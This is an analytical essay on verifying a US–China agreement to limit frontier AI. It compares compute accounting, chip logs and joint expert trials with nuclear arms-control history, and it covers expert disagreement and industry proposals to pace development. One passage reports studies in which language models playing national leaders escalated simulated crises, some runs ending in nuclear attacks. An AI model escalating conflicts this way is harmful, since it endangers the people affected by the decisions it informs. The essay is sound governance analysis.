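Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, for 90 days at 40% of peak speed. They perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If inspectors know the 40% only to within five percentage points, the true total could be 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations higher, equal to the work of 1,250 of the chips over the whole period. Unaccounted-for plutonium at a large reprocessing plant poses a similar problem.

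Power meters could narrow the range, since busy chips use more electricity than idle ones. But a meter cannot show what the chips are calculating, and a developer might make the declared work look less efficient than it was. Baker and colleagues describe both predicting how much power a job should use and detecting code written to deceive inspectors as unsolved problems.

A chip could also keep a log of the programs it ran and sign the log with a secret key built into the hardware, so that inspectors could detect later changes. Some chips already on sale have some of the necessary security features, mainly to protect customers' data. Customers who rely on those features have to trust the manufacturer. An agreement between rivals would require China to trust American-designed chips, or the United States to trust Chinese ones. The parties to the Trilateral Initiative had the same problem with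 their warhead inspection equipment.

| What inspectors would use | What it would show | How ready it was in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Logs from the chips themselves | Which programs and models the chips ran | Basic security features were on sale, but a way to prove the whole workload was not |
| Devices that copy traffic between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Researchers had outlined designs but still had to find or build suitable devices |
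| Partial reruns, with power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work is genuine and accounts for all the chips' activity | Researchers had tried reruns on a small scale, but defences against forgery were incomplete |
| Chip inventories, supported by satellite images and intelligence | Whether a country has hidden chips or data centres | Governments already had the intelligence methods, but no international inventory existed |
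| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Violations at any stage | States could start soon, but nobody knew how well this would work |

Baker and colleagues think each of their six main methods could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own. They also think rivals could probably defeat the technical methods unless much more research is done. No two governments have tried these methods on each other's data centres, so AI verification has had no equivalent of the calibration explosions of 1988.

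Even a perfect count of chips and operations would not show whether a model is dangerous. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe a neutron detector that let inspectors distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. They find no comparable measurement for AI. Researchers can examine parts of a model's internal workings, but not well enough to convince the whole field that it is safe. Baker and colleagues likewise distinguish whether a state obeyed a technical rule from whether the rule reduced the danger.

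### Where experts agree and disagree

Many leading researchers accept that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Chinese scientists also signed it. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has repeatedly dismissed that danger. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* recorded that some experts thought losing control of AI was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to need attention.

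Forecasts of timing are even weaker. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2116. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year gap mostly reflects their wording. The survey is also three years old, and AI has progressed quickly since. A negotiator would therefore be unwise to base a treaty's timetable on any one forecast.

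Some specialists want governments to deal with more immediate risks first. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue that attention to future superintelligence has drawn researchers away from military AI. They cite experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five models in a 2024 study escalated conflicts, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. Those models are long out of date, and a simulation is poor evidence of how an army would use a language model. But a study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour, and better reasoning did not prevent it.

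These differences partly explain the disagreement over limits. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control and see confidence-building measures as a first step. Others have already drafted caps on the computing power used in training. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes such a cap, asks when states should relax it, and suggests that a new organisation set the conditions. Experts who agree about the danger may still disagree about a cap, because better methods and data would let developers keep improving models below it.

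### Advice from inside the companies

The most forceful recent calls for limits have come from within the AI industry. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. These tools would make a slowdown possible, but the signatories did not ask for one.

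Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further. He called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed a law with five main parts:

- mandatory risk assessments
- testing by outsiders
- independent evaluators working inside the companies
- government power to block risky training
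- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one

He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes rules that serve the companies they are meant to restrain, for example by imposing costs that only large firms can afford. According to Asia Society, Sacks was the White House's chief AI adviser until March, when he moved to the president's council of science advisers.

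The charge fits the plan's risk assessments and resident evaluators better than its waiting period. Assessments and evaluators cost a small company proportionately more than a large one, so Anthropic could afford them more easily than a new competitor could. The waiting period would bind the companies with the strongest models first, including Anthropic, and give those behind them time to catch up. Amodei's motives also do not determine whether the measures would work, since a company can profit from a rule that the public needs.

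A waiting period in one country could also weaken that country's position. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up 28% to 42% of that lead, and three such waits could use up nearly all of it, unless China waited too or the Americans gained time elsewhere. Huxiu argues that the lead is nearly gone, citing a ranking in which users preferred the best American model to the best Chinese one only about 55% of the time. That ranking measures which answers people like in conversation, so it may be a poor measure of the hard technical work that concerns Amodei. Still, a negotiator would judge the risk to the United States very differently depending on which estimate they used.

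Governments cannot easily avoid relying on the AI companies. Asia Society observes that the knowledge of how to build and test the most advanced models lies with small teams inside these companies. In the nuclear cases, the weapons laboratories had a similar advantage in knowledge and a similar stake in the outcome, but the government funded them and owned what they made. The AI companies own their models, and their employees often own shares in them.

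The employees' letter deserves some weight because its signatories asked for something that could slow their own firms. The request was not entirely against their interests, since an international arrangement would also slow their competitors. Employees could also help verify an agreement as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowing among the few verification methods that governments could use soon, and they cite reports that AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers.

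Advisers without ties to the AI industry can still depend on it for access to models. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns as head of CAISI four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office. Fall does not have Burns's conflict of interest, but his staff can examine the leading models only under voluntary agreements with the companies.

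## Designing expert input into an AI agreement

Neither the United States nor China has publicly given technical experts a defined role in their AI talks, so both could still draw on the nuclear record when they decide on that role. Specialists disagree about how much of that record applies. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that take lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that even writers who use the comparison list many of the differences its critics point to.

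### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Governments built the first nuclear bombs and owned the materials, plants and secrets, whereas private companies build the most advanced AI models and usually decide when to release them. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of these companies to an American president, who alone can order a nuclear strike. Gibbons thinks this comparison is useful because it draws attention to the power of a few individuals, but that nuclear analogies are otherwise leading AI policy astray. The harm from a released model comes later, when people misuse it, and nothing in nuclear history resembles offering such a tool to the public.

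An AI agreement between governments would depend on how well each government controls its own companies. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Nuclear agreements offer a precedent for combining domestic and international governance. Baker points out that IAEA inspections cover many private nuclear companies, and the NPT's inspection rules required each state to set up its own system of accounting for nuclear material first.

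AI also has no scarce material like plutonium. Advanced chips come closest, but Hatz reports that supporters of controlling them concede that chips emit no radiation, which makes hidden ones harder to find, and that a trained model can spread without them. If an operator diverts 8 kg of plutonium, the plant's accounts come up 8 kg short, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so accounting would not reveal the theft. Accounting suits chips better because inspectors could count them one by one, as they count fuel assemblies.

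Fujimoto and Benz see a warning in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. Biological research, like AI, takes place in many companies and laboratories around the world and mostly serves peaceful purposes.

AI also changes faster than nuclear technology. The IAEA has used 8 kg as its figure for plutonium since the 1970s, and the physics behind it has not changed. AI developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so any limit on computation will go out of date.

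The response to Hiroshima was less united than several works in Hatz's review suggest when they contrast it with today's disagreement about the dangers of AI. Everyone knew what a bomb could do to a city, yet the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to control it, and scientists later argued for years about fallout. People worry about different dangers from AI, including help for terrorists, mistakes in military decisions and the loss of human control. This is a more serious difficulty, because a test that reveals one of these dangers may be useless for another.

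The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be the value of a small lead. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, a few extra missiles mattered little. Daley warns that a large enough lead in AI might become permanent, and that a country expecting this would have no reason to accept monitoring that alerted its rival. He therefore calls the comparison "methodological, not strategic": arms control offers ways to think about verification, but it does not show that the two sides want restraint.

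Even a temporary lead could make an agreement fragile. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of them six months ahead. In the model, computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a country that secretly restarts development can advance faster the longer the pause has lasted. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, but after two years it would need less than six.

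Once the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter a secret restart costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. Gan assumed the inputs instead of measuring them, so these figures are not forecasts, but the model shows how an agreement could weaken even while both sides complied.

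Those who draw lessons from nuclear history often make modest claims. Baker, who did most of his research as a contractor for OpenAI, expresses "qualified optimism" about one case, rules on very large training runs that inspectors would check through the chips. He thinks that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. According to Hatz, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas does not regard AI competition as a whole as an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses. Maas still finds lessons in nuclear history about norms, transparency and communities of experts.

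Ankit Panda both criticizes the nuclear comparison and uses it. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026), he and James McKeon call verification one of the areas where nuclear experience does help. They complain that writers on AI often confuse the IAEA's checks on civil industry inside a state with the checks that rival powers make on each other. They also expect the main obstacles to be political, as they were for nuclear weapons.

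The nuclear model is under strain. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) doubts that three nuclear rivals can rebuild the treaties of the superpower era, and considers agreements about AI's role in nuclear weapons more promising.

Nuclear history is therefore a poor guide to what an AI agreement should limit, but it is more useful for understanding how governments use experts, because conflicts of interest, vague instructions and suspicion of a rival's data are not specific to nuclear negotiations.

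### Before or after a political commitment

The 1958 Conference of Experts and the seismologists who began work in Geneva in 1976 both started without a political commitment to a treaty. The seismologists' work lasted better, perhaps because governments gave them the narrower job of specifying a system for exchanging data, rather than deciding whether a test ban was feasible.

Panda and McKeon advise specialists to prepare the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. They propose an "expert verification exchange" and want nuclear and AI specialists to talk to each other more. An exchange would achieve most if its members had something to build and test. A standing group of American, Chinese and other specialists could run trials before negotiations begin, much as the seismologists practised on earthquakes. It could start by checking whether two teams that count the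 chips in the same building get the same number. Later trials could test whether the teams can tell a training run from ordinary use of a model. Such trials would reveal failures when they would do little harm. The seismologists' 1991 trial did this when its four data centres disagreed.

Experience with China gives reason to doubt that expert meetings should come before official talks, since a government can use them to appear cooperative while avoiding a decision. Over 15 years, a Pentagon agency spent about $5 million on meetings between American and Chinese nuclear specialists and officials. According to CGSR, a research centre at the Livermore laboratory, the agency ended its support in 2019 because Chinese participation had declined and China would not agree to official talks.

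However, the meetings cost only about $330,000 a year, and unofficial contacts can continue when official ones stop. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, describes a dialogue between Chinese and American experts that went on while official channels were down. A group that designs and tests equipment would also produce something useful even if talks never took place.

More expert discussion alone would add little. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a count of 12 unofficial expert dialogues on AI between China and Western countries. Some already reach officials. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports on one that helps inform the talks between the US and Chinese governments. Its members want both governments to prepare for an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network, which could leave leaders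 only minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked.

The US and China made a small commitment in May 2026 by agreeing to hold a dialogue on AI. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* suggests that this could lead to more substantial agreements. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends limiting the talks to a modest exchange of technical practices and avoiding anything like an arms-control deal. Trials could fit within those limits, since neither government would have to act on the results. It would probably be best for experts to start early, with a written assignment from both governments that excludes any verdict on whether an agreement is feasible.

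### Who accepts the risk of missed violations

In 1958 officials in Washington left it to scientists to choose how small an explosion the monitoring network should be able to identify. An AI agreement will raise the same issue, because inspectors will sometimes miss a secret training run and sometimes suspect an honest developer.

Experts can help by presenting several options instead of one recommendation. Suppose inspectors check 200 honest data centres a year with a method that catches 80% of secret runs and wrongly flags 5% of honest sites, or ten a year. With the same instruments, they could catch 95% of secret runs by acting on weaker evidence. If the measurement errors follow a normal distribution, they would then wrongly flag 20% of honest sites, or 40 a year. Statisticians can calculate these figures, but governments must decide whether catching another 15% of secret runs is worth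 30 more false suspicions a year.

Politicians have good reasons to avoid such a choice. A potential cheater could learn the odds of being caught from an official figure, and opponents could say that the government had signed an agreement it knew would miss one violation in five. Politicians are therefore tempted to ask scientists for a system that "works" and leave them to decide what that means.

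But the risk exists whether or not a minister states it, and a government can put its standard in confidential instructions to its negotiators, as it could have in 1958. Panda and McKeon also warn against planning for the worst case. Governments find it hard to set extreme dangers aside when a technology could do great harm, but no inspection system can rule out every conceivable violation. A government that insists on certainty has in effect decided against an agreement, and should not present that decision as a technical finding.

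The parties also need to agree on how they will use the results. In Daley's imagined agreement between the United States and China, they decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. Experts could then report that the evidence had met an agreed standard without deciding how their governments should respond.

### Choosing the experts

Killian's 1958 panel on a test ban included no seismologists, and the engineers at Karlsruhe designed inspections for their own industry. An AI panel could repeat either mistake, since company researchers have a stake in the outcome and outsiders have less access to the models. Arms control specialists know how states cheat and negotiate but may know little about AI.

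Recent proposals favour mixed groups. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* suggests subgroups that include technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls for more scientists and technical experts in unofficial and semi-official dialogues. MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to pair senior officials with genuine technical experts, and cite the 2024 Geneva meeting, which stalled.

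An agreement would also need people who doubt it can work. A panel this varied might never agree, and politicians could then quote whichever scientist suited them.

Giving the groups different jobs would reduce this problem. Company staff could supply data and explain how their systems work, after disclosing their financial interests. People with no stake in an AI company could write the findings. Sceptics could look for ways to evade the proposed inspections. Opponents of the test ban did this well when they discovered decoupling, which shifted the argument from trust to a quantity that an experiment could measure.

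Some disagreements would remain. Fujimoto and Benz advise AI researchers and arms control specialists to describe their goals clearly, agree on a set of facts and be open about where they differ. If two members expect a higher error rate than the others, a report that explains why is more useful than one that gives a compromise figure none of them believes.

Fujimoto and Benz also suggest that AI models could one day take part in international expert communities. That would be risky for an AI agreement, because the leading models come from the companies it would restrict. Analysts could still use models to check calculations, provided people could repeat the work without them.

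### Joint experiments between rivals

American and Soviet scientists learned more from measuring explosions together than their governments had from years of accusations. According to Columbia University, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council and Yevgeny Velikhov led two joint verification projects, one of which put American seismometers in Kazakhstan.

An AI version could take place in a single data centre. The host would run a known mixture of jobs while an American and a Chinese team separately estimated how much of the work was training. The host would then reveal the true figures. If both teams missed the same hidden job, they would know the method was at fault. If only one missed it, the teams could compare their assumptions.

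An experiment risks revealing more than the participants learn from it. Hatz summarises Jeffrey Ding's research on American cooperation over nuclear safety, which found that sharing complex safety technology required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. American officials who restrict chip exports to China may not want Chinese engineers to study how American data centres work. Daley adds that better analysis of inspection data makes cheating easier to detect but also lets inspectors infer more about a developer's legitimate work. This worsens the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

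The first experiments could avoid most of these secrets by using older chips, a model that anyone can download and a building in a third country. Nuclear inspectors have used similar methods on much more sensitive equipment. Baker describes how, under New START, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Experiments on old chips could rule out methods that fail before anyone tries them in the most advanced data centres, though a method that works on old chips might not work there.

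The teams would also have to learn to work together. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes a monitoring team that did not expect to explain how it checked its equipment. The host team wanted an equal say, partly because a faulty check could make an honest country look guilty. The monitors found the host's requests intrusive, and their refusals made the host doubt that they really wanted to cooperate.

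American and Chinese teams should settle beforehand who may test the instruments and who must justify each decision. They should also agree to publish their data, since American secrecy kept outsiders from fully checking the joint measurements of 1988.

### When agreed findings go out of date

New data can look like a trick, as the American seismic revisions of January 1959 did to Soviet diplomats. In AI, new data will overturn agreed figures much more often.

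The following example is illustrative. Suppose a treaty requires countries to declare every training run that uses more than 10²⁷ operations, because the negotiators believe that a dangerous capability needs about that much. Researchers then find more efficient methods, and the computation needed for the same capability falls threefold each year. After three years a developer needs:

10²⁷ / 3³ = 10²⁷ / 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations

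The developer can now produce the capability with less than 4% of the threshold amount of computation, so it has nothing to declare. The original run would have needed about 320,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that speed for 90 days. The later run needs about 12,000 of the same chips, which are much easier to hide.

The result depends heavily on the rate. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the computation language models need to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. The table shows the example at these rates.

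| Time for the needed computation to halve | Fall per year | Operations needed after three years | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 54,000 |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 14,000 |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 2,200 |

The answers from the fastest and slowest rates differ by a factor of about 25. The estimate also used only models from 2023 or earlier, so it cannot show how much AI tools have sped up research since then.

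Experts can narrow this range by testing new models and recording how much computation each one took. They can also estimate how many developers a lower threshold would cover. But they cannot decide which capability is dangerous enough to justify a treaty, or which end of the range to plan for. If negotiators want the threshold to stay safe for three years at the fastest rate, they must start at 6.8 × 10²⁴, and many harmless projects will have to report. Planning for the slowest rate leaves a greater chance that dangerous runs will fall below the threshold.

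They must also decide whether old capabilities still matter. A treaty against help with biological weapons would need a threshold that falls over time, because the same help will be as dangerous in three years as it is today. A treaty meant only to warn each side that the other is pulling ahead could keep a high threshold, or even raise it as the largest runs grow.

Automatically lowering the threshold would not work for long. If it fell threefold a year, after six years it would be about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which about 440 of the same chips could perform in 90 days. The treaty might then cover many small companies and universities, and inspectors would need another way to decide which projects deserved attention.

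Baker suggests that negotiators start with a limited system they can easily improve. He blames the weakness of the NPT's first inspection rules partly on assumptions that did not last, such as the belief that intelligence agencies would find secret plants and report them. When governments strengthened the rules in the 1990s, they could adopt some changes, such as new inspection technology, by majority vote. Wider inspection rights needed ratification by each country, took years longer and still do not apply everywhere. An AI treaty could therefore put its threshold in an annex that the parties can amend without ratifying the whole treaty again.

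Flexible rules can become weaker. Baker notes that negotiators worried about this when they wrote the NPT's inspection rules. A legislature may also refuse to approve a limit that a committee can later tighten. One solution is to limit the technical group's power. The group could lower the threshold by up to fivefold a year on published evidence, but larger reductions and all increases would need the governments' consent.

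Regular reviews would also make new data look less like a trick, because both sides would expect the reviews. The NPT's members meet every five years, which would be far too slow for an AI agreement. In Gan's example, the pause is sustainable for only about 19 months, and in the threshold example, the computation needed falls to a third after one year. Reviews every six months, with each side's data open to the other, would be more realistic.

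### Advisers whom opponents will trust

The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, and the most thorough answers to its technical objections came only afterward. A government that wants an AI treaty should therefore prepare its expert witnesses before it signs. Since a treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate, the witnesses must be people whom some doubtful senators already respect.

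Leading sceptics in Congress could nominate specialists to the standing group. The nominees would need security clearances, access to the trial data and permission to criticise the results in public. Before the trials, they could write down what evidence would satisfy them. If they still opposed the treaty afterwards, the public could judge whether they had changed their standard.

Opponents may use this access to ask for more. Daley describes how this can become a cycle. Negotiators protect secrets by limiting what inspectors see, which leaves some uncertainty. Opponents at home cite that uncertainty to demand more inspection, which threatens more secrets. Many critics also raise objections that engineers cannot answer, as many senators did in 1999.

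Advisers need to reassure the few legislators whose votes are open, not win over committed opponents, and a small concession may help. Baker recounts that New START required the two countries to share missile test flight data because some senators insisted on it. The chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, thought the treaty did not need the data for verification. Sharing the data did not stop the treaty from taking effect, and it gave cautious senators something familiar. Such concessions make sense when they give up little and reveal little, but they would be a mistake if they exposed secrets that the other side refused to share.

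A political agreement, like the one with Iran, would not need Senate approval. But the next president could easily leave it, so the government would still need advisers whom both Democrats and Republicans trust.

China's legislature is unlikely to defy the country's leaders, but security officials could block an agreement before it reached a vote. Chinese scientists in a standing group would need access to the leadership, as Velikhov had to Gorbachev, and enough credibility with the security agencies to explain why a foreign inspector's instrument was safe.

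Trusted advisers also take years to train. Mayhew and colleagues warn that future negotiators may lose the capacity to conduct talks while negotiations are stalled, and stress that verification takes practical experience as well as expertise. Nuclear specialists are trying to preserve these skills. For example, an expert panel on verifying disarmament is due to present six policy memos in Geneva on 10 December, according to UNIDIR's *Exploring verification pathways* (2026). Few people in AI have comparable experience, and trials would give younger engineers, congressional staff and military officers a chance to gain it before a treaty depends on their advice.
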